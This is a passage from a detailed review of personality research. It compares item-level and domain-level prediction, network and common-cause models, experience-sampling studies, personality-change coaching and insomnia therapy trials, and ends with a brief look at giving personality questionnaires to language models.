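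| Stewart and colleagues | 6,126 | 53 | 60 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Mõttus and colleagues | 3,561 | 10 | 240 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

In the British data, items explained about 30% more variation than domains on average and predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes better. Items explained 21.2% of the variation in education, and domains explained 13.6%. To check that the method did not simply favor longer formulas, Seeboth and Mõttus simulated data in which five latent traits produced both the items and the outcomes. In these simulations, the domain scores predicted the outcomes better 83% of the time.

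This is good evidence that the advantage of items is not only a statistical artifact. But each simulated item reflected just one of the five traits, while many real items reflect two or more. A formula with 50 weights can account for this overlap, so it may measure the traits better than simple averages can. This could explain some of the items' advantage even if items predicted outcomes only because they reflect the traits.

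#### Larger questionnaires and other outcomes

Stewart and colleagues studied American adults, using a questionnaire with 15 facets. Items were the best predictors of 51 of the 53 outcomes, and facets were the best predictors of the other two. The percentages are much higher than in the British study, probably because many outcomes, such as well-being and forgiveness, resembled personality traits, and because people reported all the outcomes themselves. Someone who tends to describe themselves favorably will do so both on the personality questionnaire and when reporting outcomes.

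Item formulas were also more specific to the outcomes they were built for. Stewart and colleagues tested how well a formula for one outcome predicted the others, on a scale where 1 means about as well as those outcomes' own formulas. In the first of their two surveys, the average was 0.45 for domains, 0.40 for facets and 0.31 for items. Domain scores may predict outcomes partly because people with desirable traits tend to have desirable lives, without doing much to predict which desirable things each person has.

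The third study, of Estonian adults, had the longest questionnaire and the largest advantage for items. Its outcomes were education, body weight and eight habits, such as exercise, smoking and eating sweets. The percentages in the table are based on the average of each person's own answers and those of someone who knew them well, where both were available. With self-ratings alone, the medians were 4.1% for domains, 5.6% for facets and 8.1% for items.

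Items that nearly repeated the outcome accounted for only part of the advantage. Items predicted 14.1% of the variation in body weight, and the formula still predicted 8.1% after Mõttus and colleagues removed the contributions of the two overeating items. Between 37 and 143 items had nonzero weights, depending on the outcome. Mõttus and colleagues compare this to genetics, where thousands of variants may each have a tiny effect on a trait. But the number of items is weak evidence for this comparison. If a single trait caused all the answers, many items would still have nonzero weights, because each would add a little information about that trait.

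In the British and American studies, the advantage of single items over broad trait domains in predicting an outcome had almost no relation to how broad judges rated that outcome. Many psychologists had expected broad traits to predict broad outcomes best, and single items to be useful mainly for specific habits.

The size of that advantage varied between studies. In the British and American studies, the domains captured more than three-quarters of what the items could predict. In the Estonian study they captured less than half, perhaps because its 240 items cover many more nuances. Using only the domains may be reasonable for a short description of a person, but probably not for finding out what leads to obesity or early death.

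#### Whether the domains do any of the work

When Seeboth and Mõttus removed the five most predictive items for each outcome, the domain scores' predictive power fell by 19%, compared with about 1% when they removed five random items. Under a common cause, the most predictive items would tend to have the highest loadings, so removing them should reduce predictive power somewhat more than removing random ones. A difference this large suggests that the domain scores predicted outcomes partly through particular nuances.

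They also made predictions from the items' residuals and still explained 5.1% of the variation. Stewart and colleagues explained 20.0% after removing the variation in the items that facets and domains explained. Both teams conclude that much of the information about outcomes is specific to individual items.

This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a full set of residuals still contains the broad trait. If three items correlate 0.5 with one another, the best prediction of each item is one-third of the sum of the other two. If we subtract this prediction from each item and add the three residuals, we get one-third of the original total score. A regression on the residuals can therefore rebuild the score the researchers meant to remove. The penalty on large weights makes this harder but does not prevent it.

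The problem barely affects the evidence that single nuances are heritable and stable. In a scale of ten items that correlate 0.3 with each other, the trait accounts for less than 2% of the variation in any one residual. Its influence becomes noticeable only when an analyst combines the residuals. The comparison between raw items and domain scores is still the better evidence because it doesn't use residuals.

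#### Length of life

*Personality nuances and mortality risk* (Stephan, Sutin and colleagues, 2025) combined four long-running studies with more than 22,000 participants. The studies used questionnaires of 10 to 26 items and tracked deaths for 6 to 28 years. Higher scores on "active", an extraversion item, had the strongest link with a lower risk of dying, with a hazard ratio of 0.79 (a death rate about 21% lower). "Organized", "responsible", "hardworking" and several other items had ratios between 0.87 and 0.91.

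Single items added little to predictions from their own domains, but all the items together predicted mortality better than the five domains did. We would expect this if many nuances each contribute a little. The result for "active" also resembles the earlier finding on frailty. But people may be less active because they are already ill, and health, behavior and other psychological factors accounted for part of the links.

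### The 2016 debate about traits as causes

Mõttus's argument for proportionality appeared with 19 commentaries from other psychologists. In *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, Asendorpf (2016) went further than Mõttus, arguing that broad traits are useful for describing people and predicting outcomes but generally not for explaining them. He cited a 1959 study in which the best predictor of whether psychiatric patients would relapse was the thickness of their files. A thick file is a sign of long and complicated problems, but its thickness doesn't indicate what they are or how to prevent a relapse. In the same way, conscientiousness may predict a long life because it combines many separate habits, only some of which affect health.

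Baumert, Schmitt and Blum (2016), in *Beware of Indirect Effects*, replied that a real trait can fail the proportionality test. Suppose extraversion makes people both sociable and dominant. Sociable people find partners more easily, while dominant people endanger their relationships. Suppose also that extraversion has a loading of 0.6 on each facet, and that, on some standardized scale, one unit of sociability raises the chance of being married by 0.3 and one unit of dominance lowers it by 0.3. Extraversion's two effects on marriage then cancel, since 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0. Sociability correlates 0.19 with being married and dominance −0.19, so extraversion fails the test despite its equal loadings, even though it causes both facets and affects marriage through each of them.

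The example shows that unequal correlations do not rule out a common cause, but it works only if the facets have effects of their own, which the strict version of the common-cause model does not allow. Mõttus answered that if extraversion exists apart from sociability and dominance, researchers should measure it without those items and then test its relation to marriage. Baumert and colleagues also wanted a definition of extraversion that does not rely on the behaviors it is supposed to explain. They mentioned Eysenck's theory that extraverts' brains respond differently to stimulation, which researchers could test by giving people a stimulant and checking whether their sociability and dominance both change.

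Other critics defended traits without assuming a common cause. In *Composites Can Be Causal Too*, van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016) argued that a sum can be a cause even if nothing unobserved produces its parts. For example, the number of people on a train affects how long it takes to find a seat, and once we know the total, the number of women adds no information. Several eating habits might likewise contribute to obesity through their sum, whichever of them a person has. But a composite may explain one outcome and not another. The total number of passengers, for instance, would not be enough to predict the number of high heels on the train.

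Costantini and Perugini (2016) made a similar argument, working from the network view. A traffic jam consists of cars, but we can still say it made someone late for work. On this view, extraversion could affect a person's life even if it is only a pattern among behaviors. The dispute is then partly about the best level of description. This argument leaves open whether a change in one behavior would spread to the others.

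The participants later agreed on some points. In *Descriptive, Predictive and Explanatory Personality Research* (2020), Baumert and Costantini joined Mõttus, Wood and colleagues in calling for models with many more dimensions than the usual five or six.

### Why specific items do not establish a network

A network requires behaviors to influence one another, but the prediction studies mostly concern how behaviors relate to outcomes outside the questionnaire. If overeating raises body weight and liking excitement does not, we still don't know whether overeating affects liking excitement. A common trait could produce both tendencies, while only the part of overeating that the trait does not explain affects weight. The items would then satisfy local independence and still fail the proportionality test. Findings about genes that affect a single item, or about coaching that changes a single nuance,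 have the same limitation unless researchers also look for later changes in other items.

A network can also pass the test. In the earlier network, party-going, talkativeness and cheerfulness influence one another without a latent trait, and their correlations match loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If each behavior also directly affects a person's number of friends, by 0.155, 0.096 and 0.065 units, the total correlations with the number of friends are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.18. These equal the loadings times 0.30, which is the same pattern that would appear if the behaviors were related to the number of friends only through a single trait that had a correlation of 0.30 with it.

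An item may predict an outcome even if the behavior it describes doesn't affect that outcome. Seeboth and Mõttus point out that the item may be related to another nuance that the questionnaire doesn't measure. They again compare this to genetics, where a variant with no effect on a disease may predict it because people tend to inherit that variant together with one that does have an effect. Nuances might be related because they influence each other, as in a network, or because they serve the same goal. If they only serve the same goal, persuading someone to change the behavior in the item would change neither the other nuance nor the outcome.

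## Repeated measurements of the same person

If talking to people improves a person's mood, talkative hours should tend to come before cheerful ones. A one-time questionnaire can't show this order, so researchers use experience sampling, in which people answer a few questions on their phones several times a day, often for a week or more. The questions are about states, meaning how someone feels or acts at the moment, or has felt or acted since the last report.

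*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites findings that differences between people make up only 18% to 33% of the variation in states from the five domains. The rest is variation within each person, including errors in the answers, so even a strong extravert has many quiet hours.

In *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp and colleagues mention very frequent measurement as a way to tell networks from latent traits without an experiment. Causes come before their effects, so if talkativeness at noon predicts cheerfulness at three o'clock, even after the analyst controls for cheerfulness at noon, the later mood can't have caused the earlier talking, though something else may have caused both.

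### Three networks from one set of reports

Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues (2016), in *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data*, use a multilevel model, which estimates both the typical pattern across people and each person's departures from it. For one person,

yₜ = μ + B(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

where yₜ lists the person's states at report t, μ lists their own averages, B contains the effects of the previous report, and εₜ is whatever the previous report doesn't predict. This is Mottus and Allerhand's updating rule with averages and noise added.

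The model produces three networks. The lagged network shows the effects in B as arrows. If the arrow from energy to cheerfulness is 0.2, someone whose energy is one unit above their own average should be 0.2 units more cheerful than usual at the next report, other things being equal. The same-moment network shows the partial correlations within εₜ, which have no direction. The between-person network shows the partial correlations among people's averages.

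*Can the Big Five Explain Both Interindividual Differences and Intraindividual Changes* points out that when people answer a questionnaire only once, the factors researchers find blend patterns between people with patterns within them. For example, tiredness and poor concentration might correlate because people concentrate badly when they are tired, or because people who are generally more tired also tend to concentrate worse in general.

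Patterns within and between people can run in opposite directions, so Epskamp and colleagues argue that the right network depends on the intervention. For example, running for ten minutes raises a person's heart rate, as the within-person networks would show, but taking up running for good may lower it, as the between-person network would suggest. Trait theories mostly concern lasting levels, so effects over a few hours are relevant to them only if they add up to lasting differences.

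### Energy and exercise

Epskamp and colleagues tried the model on data from *Within- and between individual variability of personality characteristics and physical exercise* (2017). One sample had 26 people who reported three times a day, and the other had 62 who reported five times a day. Together they made 3,516 reports, at least two hours apart. In each report, they rated 16 states from neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, such as "worried", "outgoing" and "organized", and how much they had exercised since the last report.

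States from the same domain tended to cluster in all three networks. Mottus and Allerhand consider this compatible both with direct links between the states and with shared influences missing from the model.

People felt more energetic than usual around the time they exercised, and less energetic at the next report. They were also less outgoing after exercising. Mottus and Allerhand add that people tended to exercise after reporting more energy than usual. In the between-person network, people who exercised more on average felt more adventurous and more self-disciplined, but the lagged network had no link between exercise and feeling adventurous.

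The two samples agreed fairly well in an analysis of exercise and four extraversion states. Their link strengths correlated at 0.82 for the lagged network, 0.94 for the same-moment network and 0.70 for the between-person network.

A shared cause that rises and falls slowly would normally make energy and exercise go together both at the same moment and a few hours later. The change of sign therefore suggests a direct effect, presumably that exercise is tiring. Time of day could also explain the change. If many people exercise after work, their next report comes late in the evening, when they would be tired anyway. Even if exercise does reduce energy, this doesn't show that the states within a domain, such as feeling outgoing and feeling happy, influence one another.

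### A shared cause that changes over time

The common-cause model also has a version for repeated reports, called the dynamic factor model. With one latent variable, it says that

stateₜ = loading × causeₜ + residualₜ,

causeₜ = φ × causeₜ₋₁ + shockₜ,

where φ is how strongly the cause persists from one report to the next. The cause might be a good mood that lasts for an afternoon. No state affects any other.

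An analyst who fits a lagged network to such data will still find arrows. Suppose the cause has loadings of 0.8 on feeling outgoing, 0.7 on being talkative and 0.6 on being cheerful, that φ is 0.6, and that the residuals are pure noise. With many reports, the analyst would get these lagged effects:

| Earlier state | Effect on later outgoingness | Effect on later talkativeness | Effect on later cheerfulness |
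|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Talkative | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Cheerful | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Feeling outgoing seems to raise later talkativeness by 0.22, while talkativeness seems to raise later outgoingness by only 0.15. The estimates differ because outgoingness has the highest loading on the shared cause, not because it drives the other two states. The high loading makes it the best indicator of the cause's earlier level, and the cause persists to the later measurement.

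*Group integrative dynamic factor models with application to multiple subject brain connectivity* (2023), a paper about brain activity, gives a general form of this result. A dynamic factor model can be rewritten as a lagged network in which nearly every variable may be connected to every other. With a single cause, each row in the table of effects is a multiple of every other row, as in the example (apart from rounding). This is the same product form as in the four-way test for spillover. If the residuals also persist, the effects of states on themselves no longer fit this form, but the effects between different states still do. Lagged arrows are therefore weak evidence for a network, but a clear departure from the product form would be evidence against a single changing cause.

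Epskamp and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 5,927 observations from 129 people in an earlier study of mindfulness treatment. Before treatment, the participants had repeatedly rated how cheerful, pleasant, relaxed, sad, worried and fearful they felt. With one minor exception, the lagged and same-moment networks looked as they would if a single persistent latent variable produced all six states.

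The between-person network did not fit a single cause. "Sad" and "relaxed" had the most connections, so a single cause should have produced a strong negative link between them. One estimation method found a positive link, and two others found none. The positive link may well be due to chance, because it barely reached significance and Epskamp and colleagues had not corrected for the number of tests. The missing negative link is harder to explain with a single cause, although 129 averages are not many for estimating a network. If the result holds, a shared mood explains how a person's feelings change over a day better than it explains why some people are sadder than others.

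Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, compared the two kinds of model more directly, but on simulated data. They used five latent traits to generate answers to 20 items from 10 imaginary people at 30 points in time. A dynamic latent variable model and a lagged network reproduced similar shares of the answers (54% and 55%), but the latent variable model recovered the true correlation structure much better. It scored 0.26 and the network 0.99, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that the estimate had nothing in common with the true structure.

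The comparison was bound to favor latent variables because they had generated the data. It still shows that a lagged network can predict answers as well as a latent-variable model while being almost entirely wrong about how those answers are related. Good prediction in real data is therefore weak evidence for direct links. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* also notes that the two kinds of model have similar formulations for time series, as they do for one-time answers.

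### Timing and errors in the reports

A lagged network can be misleading even when the states do influence one another. Suppose a one-unit rise in outgoingness raises cheerfulness by 0.3 units an hour later, and half of any change in either state remains after an hour. The arrow from outgoingness to cheerfulness would be 0.15 if reports were four hours apart. If they were eight hours apart it would be 0.02, an effect the analyst would probably miss.

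Long gaps between reports can also create arrows where there is no direct link. If cheerfulness in turn raises patience by 0.3 units an hour later, and patience fades at the same rate, reports two hours apart will show an arrow of 0.09 from outgoingness to patience, because outgoingness affects patience through cheerfulness.

Many psychological effects probably take minutes or less. For example, Epskamp and colleagues note that bodily discomfort immediately makes it harder to enjoy oneself. Such effects end up in the same-moment network, which has no arrows to show which way the effect runs. The problem is much worse in longitudinal studies with years between measurements. Mottus and Allerhand point out that doing something silly is unlikely to make a person sad three years later.

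Errors in the answers can create false arrows, much as they create false edges in one-time data. Suppose a person's energy carries over from one report to the next with an effect of 0.6, and cheerfulness correlates 0.5 with energy at the same moment but has no effect on later energy. If energy ratings correlate only 0.8 with real energy, the estimated carry-over falls to 0.34 and a false arrow of 0.10 appears from cheerfulness to later energy, because cheerfulness contains information about real energy that the rating doesn't.

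The standard model also assumes that reports are equally spaced in time and that the effects stay the same throughout the study. The overnight gap violates the first assumption, so analysts often leave out the step from the last report of one day to the first report of the next.

### Networks of single people

The links may differ from person to person, so an average network may not describe any individual accurately. With enough reports from each person, researchers can instead estimate a separate network for each one.

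Beck and Jackson (2020), in *Consistency and Change in Idiographic Personality*, estimated separate networks for each of 372 people, who made 17,715 reports over two years. The networks' structure differed widely from person to person. Between two periods, each person's network of same-moment links was consistent on average, but the network of lagged links, from one moment to the next, was not. Some people's networks hardly changed, while others' changed a great deal.

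Part of this variety is probably noise. Each participant made about 48 reports on average, divided between the two periods. That is very few for estimating a network of nine states, which has 36 possible same-moment links and 81 possible lagged effects, counting the effects of states on themselves. Noise would make people look more different than they are and the lagged networks look especially unstable.

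*Idiographic Time-Varying Networks of Personality Facets* used more data per person (31,564 surveys from 392 people), but again only the same-moment networks were acceptably reliable. This is a difficulty for the network model, because only the lagged networks could suggest a direction of influence.

The same study tested whether the links stay constant and found that 77% of the same-moment networks and 75% of the lagged networks changed within two to three weeks. This seems to conflict with the consistency that Beck and Jackson found over two years, but both could be true if a person's network fluctuates from week to week around a typical pattern. The changes were modestly related to how much the pleasantness of people's situations varied, but not to their traits or well-being.

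Larger events seem to matter less than one might expect. In *Detecting Idiographic Personality Change*, Beck and Jackson (2022) surveyed 388 people weekly for 60 weeks. How people's characteristics varied together changed for a fair number of them, but the timing had little to do with events in their lives. In *Idiographic personality coherence*, they compared people's networks from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The same-moment networks were again quite consistent on average, with large differences between people.

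#### The five domains within one person

Beck and Jackson describe a 2001 study by Nesselroade and Molenaar in which only a third of the participants had a personality structure similar to the population's. Beck and Jackson conclude from this and later studies that most individuals do not match the five domains.

Other results look more favorable to the domains. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* analyzed daily reports from 1,041 people in three samples and found that five factors fit well both between people and within them. The two findings are compatible, since the within-person analysis describes a typical pattern and many individuals may depart from it. Chen and colleagues built a model on this idea, with loadings that everyone shares and individual deviations from them. It predicted real answers better than the existing methods they compared it with.

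Differences between individuals do not by themselves favor either explanation. The links in a network can be stronger in one person than in another, and the loadings in a common-cause model can differ in the same way. Such differences are more of a problem for the idea that the same five causes work identically in everyone.

Trait theorists can also reply, as with the population of clones, that a lack of variation hides a trait's effects. If a person's extraversion stays constant during a two-week study, it can't produce correlations among that person's reports.

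## Programs that try to change personality

Researchers can try to change a trait instead of waiting for it to vary. If a program makes people more sociable, researchers can check whether those people also become more assertive or less anxious.

*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a smartphone app called PEACH on 1,523 adults. Participants chose one of the five domains to increase or decrease, but the app did not offer the option of increasing neuroticism. For three months they chatted with an automated coach that set small tasks, gave feedback and encouraged them to reflect on themselves. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most popular goals were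 to become less neurotic (about 27% of participants), more conscientious (26%) and more extraverted (25%).

People who received the coaching reported larger changes than people randomly assigned to wait a month before starting. Those who wanted to increase on a trait reported a rise of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted to decrease reported a fall of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners noticed the increases (0.35) but did not reliably notice the decreases (0.22). The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended, but the waiting group had also started the program by then, so the later results have no randomized comparison.

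These figures are for whole domains, so an increase of 0.52 in extraversion could mean that every facet rose by a similar amount, or that one facet rose a lot and the others barely rose.

### Testing whether the whole domain moved

To tell these cases apart, researchers add an intercept to the common-cause equation:

item score = intercept + loading × latent trait + residual.

An item's intercept is the average answer of people at the trait's zero point. The earlier items on liking parties, talking to strangers and laughing easily have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If coaching changes only extraversion, raising it by 0.5, the average answers rise by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If instead liking parties rises by 0.40 and the other two items don't change, no change in extraversion fits all three. The analyst can match the data only by letting the intercepts change, which means that people with the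 same level of extraversion now answer differently.

Measurement invariance testing checks for this in steps. The analyst first lets loadings and intercepts differ between occasions, then holds the loadings equal, and finally holds the intercepts equal too. If the model fits much worse at the last step, the items did not change in proportion to their loadings. A 2015 study of cognitive training used the same method and found that people's gains on several reasoning tests could not all come from a gain in general intelligence.

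In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) applied the test to the 552 participants in the PEACH trial who also answered the questionnaire after the coaching. Of these, 168 wanted to become less neurotic, 140 more conscientious and 110 more extraverted. The questionnaire has three facets in each domain and four items in each facet, so the researchers could test whether the facets within a domain moved together and whether the items within a facet did. They counted a drop of more than 0.002 in an index of fit (where 1 is perfect) as a violation. In simulated data, this rule detected 73% of real violations and wrongly flagged 3% of cases without one.

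Forcing the loadings to stay the same worsened the fit only a little, so coaching apparently did not change how strongly the facets were related to their domain. Forcing the intercepts to stay the same worsened it more. This step adds four constraints for the people who had chosen a given domain, so chi-square should rise by about 4 if the facets moved in proportion. It rose by 65 for extraversion, 40 for conscientiousness and 14 for neuroticism.

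The table gives the self-reported change in each facet, in standard deviations, for the people who had chosen that domain.

| Goal | Facet | End of coaching | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraverted | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | Energy | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| More conscientious | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| | Organization | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 | 0.19 |
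| Less neurotic | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |

The changes in assertiveness, energy and responsibility were not statistically significant.

#### What the extraversion result rules out

The three extraversion facets together had a reliability of 0.77, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between them. Coaching raised sociability by about 0.89. If it did so only by raising extraversion, and the facets have similar loadings, assertiveness and energy should have risen by about the same amount. If the facets instead correlate because sociability directly affects the other two, each should have risen by about 0.89 × 0.53 = 0.47. They rose by 0.12 and 0.20, and they did not catch up in the following three months, when indirect effects would have had time to appear. With only 110 people, the true increases could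 be 0.3 or even 0.4, so some of the change in sociability may have spread to the other two facets.

The result is therefore a problem for the simple version of each account. It still fits a common cause if the coaching taught people to be sociable without making them more extraverted. It also fits a network in which energy makes people sociable but not the reverse.

Participants may also have worked on only some facets of the trait they chose. Olaru and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Sun and Goodwin in which people could pick only three facets to change. People in that study preferred sociability to assertiveness and energy, and productiveness to organization and responsibility, which roughly matches what changed in the trial. The trial participants who chose extraversion were mostly men and mostly single, and may have cared more about finding a partner than about leading meetings. The researchers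 could not check this explanation because they did not ask trial participants how much they wanted to change each facet.

Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. People with unusually low scores tend to score closer to average the next time, partly because chance lowered their first score. Before the coaching, those who chose extraversion were 1.11 standard deviations below the other participants in sociability, but only 0.40 below them in assertiveness and energy, so regression could raise sociability the most. But this can't explain the conscientiousness results, because responsibility started 1.14 below and did not recover. The waiting groups in the original trial also did not move toward their goals during the month they waited.

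#### Single items and new readings of a question

In four of the nine facets, the items also changed by different amounts. People who wanted to become less neurotic reported being more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, which lowered their score on the depression facet, but they did not report feeling sad or depressed less often. Someone who saw only the facet score would probably have misunderstood what had improved.

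Among people who wanted to be more extraverted, agreement with "Has an assertive personality" rose by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, while the other three assertiveness items stayed the same. Olaru and colleagues suggest that participants may have understood assertiveness differently from the people who wrote the questionnaire, or changed in a way that the other items don't cover. The coaching may also have changed what participants took the word to mean. Their answers could then change without any change in their behavior, and one nuance would seem to have changed on its own.

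Ratings by other people could help with this problem, but were not very informative here. Friends and relatives reported no significant change in eight of the nine facets. The exception was assertiveness, which they rated 0.40 higher at the follow-up in people who had wanted to be more extraverted. Those people reported little change in assertiveness themselves. With nine facets and two later measurements, we would expect about one such result by chance. Most of the raters knew the participants very well, so they may have been slow to revise an old impression. They also answered only two items per facet, and at the follow-up only 54 people in the extraversion group had ratings from others.

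Only 36% of the original participants completed the questionnaire after the coaching, and they were slightly more conscientious than those who dropped out. The conclusions also depend somewhat on how the researchers analyzed and summarized the data. In a 2021 version of *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, they concluded that the coaching had affected whole domains "with only some exceptions", but in the published version they emphasized the differences between facets. The later reading seems better for extraversion and conscientiousness, but all three facets of neuroticism fell, and their changes were fairly close to proportional.

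### Changes in traits that people did not choose

Olaru and colleagues compared each group with participants who had chosen other domains. They expected no violations of invariance in these comparison groups, but found violations in seven of the nine facets. The three facets of conscientiousness also changed unequally among people who had not chosen to work on it. The chi-square increase was 58, where about 4 was expected, compared with 6 for extraversion and 7 for neuroticism.

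Some of this may be a human counterpart of drift, the change that appears whichever trait is targeted. Participants became more comfortable with themselves even if they had not tried to become less neurotic. All of them had spent three months reflecting on themselves and practicing new habits, so their scores on this item could have risen whichever trait they had chosen.

Spillover is easier to see in a program that teaches different traits at different times. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) followed 165 people through eight weekly group sessions. The first four sessions covered stress and emotions and aimed to raise emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). The last four covered social skills and aimed to raise extraversion. On a five-point scale, extraversion rose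 by 0.16 points during the first half and by only 0.07 during the second. Emotional stability rose by 0.32 points in each half.

Extraversion therefore rose at least as much while people were learning to handle stress as while they were practicing social skills. Calmer people may find it easier to talk to others, which would fit a network of direct links, or the sessions may have changed something that affects both traits. But participants met the same small group every week, chose a training partner in the first session and planned social activities between sessions. Any of these could have raised extraversion directly from the start. The difference between the two halves may also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap. The program had a waiting group, but this analysis did not use it.

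Küchler and colleagues used the same questionnaire as the PEACH trial and modeled each domain with the same three facets, but their data passed the invariance test, possibly because everyone followed the same course, while users of the app could concentrate on the facet they cared about most. A desire to please the researchers could also make a domain look unified. Someone who knows that a course is meant to increase extraversion may give slightly higher answers to every extraversion item, which would look much like a rise in the latent trait.

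The researchers partly addressed this with a reaction-time test, which measures how quickly people pair words such as "talkative" with themselves. People can't adjust their answers on such a test as easily as on a questionnaire. Their associations between themselves and extraversion rose during the first half of the course, but those with calmness did not rise, although people described themselves as much more emotionally stable. On the questionnaire, extraversion fell slightly over the following year, while emotional stability held.

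#### Placebos and expectations

Placebo programs show how much people change when they expect to, and serve the same purpose as neutral examples in fine-tuning. *Can personality be deliberately changed?* reports a trial in which 3,434 adults either took eight weeks of online training in a character strength they had chosen, took a placebo program, or were in a waiting group. The real training raised momentary expressions of the chosen strength more than the placebo did. But both programs produced similar gains in the strength as a lasting trait, in extraversion, and in agreeableness, and similar decreases in neuroticism. People who knew the participants saw no difference between the groups in how much their strengths had changed.

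Without the placebo group, the trial might have suggested that the effects of training one strength spread to three broad domains. A simpler explanation is that people thought better of themselves after weeks of structured activity. Because of the halo effect, even a small rise in self-esteem could look like spillover.

Expectations may affect results even without a program. *What Explains Personality Change Intervention Effects?* reports three online studies with 2,094 people in total. Some participants worked on improving themselves and others on accepting themselves. Both groups moved closer to the personality they wanted, but so did people on a waiting list, by about the same amount. The third study suggested that the program's advertising had attracted people who expected to change, or had led participants to report change.

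This conflicts with the PEACH trial, whose waiting groups did not move toward their goals. But those groups waited only one month, while the programs in the other studies lasted three. Some effects of coaching are also specific to the trait people choose to change. In an earlier two-week study with text messages, people who chose to become more self-disciplined improved more in self-discipline than in openness to new activities, and the reverse was true for people who chose openness. Participants may have expected this pattern because they chose their own goals, but a general rise in self-esteem would not easily produce it.

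Psychotherapy offers another comparison, because most patients seek it to feel better, not to change their personality. Olaru and colleagues cite a review of 207 clinical studies in which neuroticism fell the most and extraversion rose the second most. Most of the change came in the first weeks, and it leveled off after eight to ten weeks. The two traits might have a common cause, but patients who are less depressed also tend to go out more, which the questionnaire counts as extraversion.

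### Treatments that act on particular symptoms

*Network characteristics of the youth's insomnia and emotional symptoms and their gender differences* cites a review of drugs for fatigue in people with major depression. Drugs that act on dopamine or noradrenaline, two of the brain's chemical messengers, worked best against fatigue and lack of energy. If antidepressants relieved symptoms only by reducing an underlying depression, these drugs should also work better than others against guilt and sadness. If they don't, they probably act on fatigue partly in some other way. That would be evidence against a single common cause, but it would not show that less fatigue improves a person's mood.

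Some researchers try to separate these routes by adding the treatment to a network of symptoms as one more variable, with one value for treated people and another for everyone else. *Maintaining Outcomes of Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression* explains the method. If the treatment still correlates with a symptom after controlling for all the other symptoms, researchers call this a direct effect. Other symptoms may improve indirectly, through their links with the directly affected ones. Using this method, Boschloo and colleagues found that Deprexis, an online program for depression, had direct effects on guilt, poor concentration, fatigue and sleep problems.

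A common cause can produce similar results. Suppose a treatment works only by reducing underlying depression, with which it correlates −0.3, and each of nine symptoms has a loading of 0.7. The treatment then correlates −0.21 with every symptom. Controlling for the other eight symptoms reduces each correlation to about −0.03. In a real sample, the analyst's method might remove most of these weak edges but keep a few by chance, which would look like direct effects on particular symptoms. Randomly assigning people to the treatment makes the estimated total effect on each symptom trustworthy, but not the division of that effect into direct and indirect effects.

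#### Which symptoms of insomnia change first

Network intervention analysis repeats this procedure at several points during a treatment. Blanken and colleagues introduced it in 2019 with data from people who had both insomnia and symptoms of depression. The treatment was cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia, which limits the time people spend in bed and teaches them to connect the bed with sleep and to question their worries about sleeping badly. Difficulty falling asleep and staying asleep improved first, and dissatisfaction with sleep improved after about four weeks. The researchers concluded that the therapy mainly acts on the core sleep problems and relieves other symptoms through their links to those problems.

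The sequence fits a network, but it might also reflect how quickly each part of the therapy works. *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia* describes a trial that compared the behavioral and cognitive parts. The behavioral part worked faster, but the effects of the cognitive part lasted longer. If the behavioral part mainly helps people stay asleep and the cognitive part changes how they feel about their sleep, the two symptoms would improve in that order even without a link between them.

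Randomized trials at least confirm that insomnia therapy reduces depression. *Effectiveness of app-based cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia on preventing major depressive disorder* compared 354 young people who received the therapy through an app with 354 who received general health education. After two sessions, the groups had almost the same depression scores. After four, the therapy group scored 1.0 point lower, and it was still 0.8 points lower six months into follow-up. Leaving out the questionnaire's item about sleep did not change the results after four sessions or at the end of treatment, so the difference did not come from counting better sleep as less depression.

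The effect was small compared with the improvement in both groups. During treatment, depression scores fell by 7.0 points with the therapy and by 5.9 points with health education. Without a comparison group, researchers could easily have attributed the whole 7.0-point drop to better sleep. *From Better Sleep to Improved Mood*, a 2026 review, likewise contrasts an early study in which depression fell by 57% with later meta-analyses that found small to moderate effects.

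Even this smaller effect might not come from better sleep. *Does online insomnia treatment reduce depressive symptoms?* notes that the therapy encourages exercise and a regular daily routine, both of which resemble treatments for depression. People who learn to question gloomy thoughts about sleep may also begin to question other gloomy thoughts. A trial could test bedtime restriction alone, which reduces insomnia even without the other components. If people's sleep improved first and their mood improved afterward, a direct link from sleep to mood would become a more likely explanation.

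## Questionnaires given to language models

Researchers can give language models the same questionnaires they give people and look for factors in the answers. Ye, Jin and colleagues review this work in *Large language model psychometrics* (2025). When they describe a trait or other "construct" in a model, they mean only a systematic pattern in its responses and make no claim about feelings behind it.

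### Who counts as a respondent

Factor analysis needs respondents whose answers differ. Some researchers treat each model as one respondent, so 50 models take the place of 50 people. Others treat each run of a single model as a respondent. A model usually picks its next word partly at random, so it may answer the same question with a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

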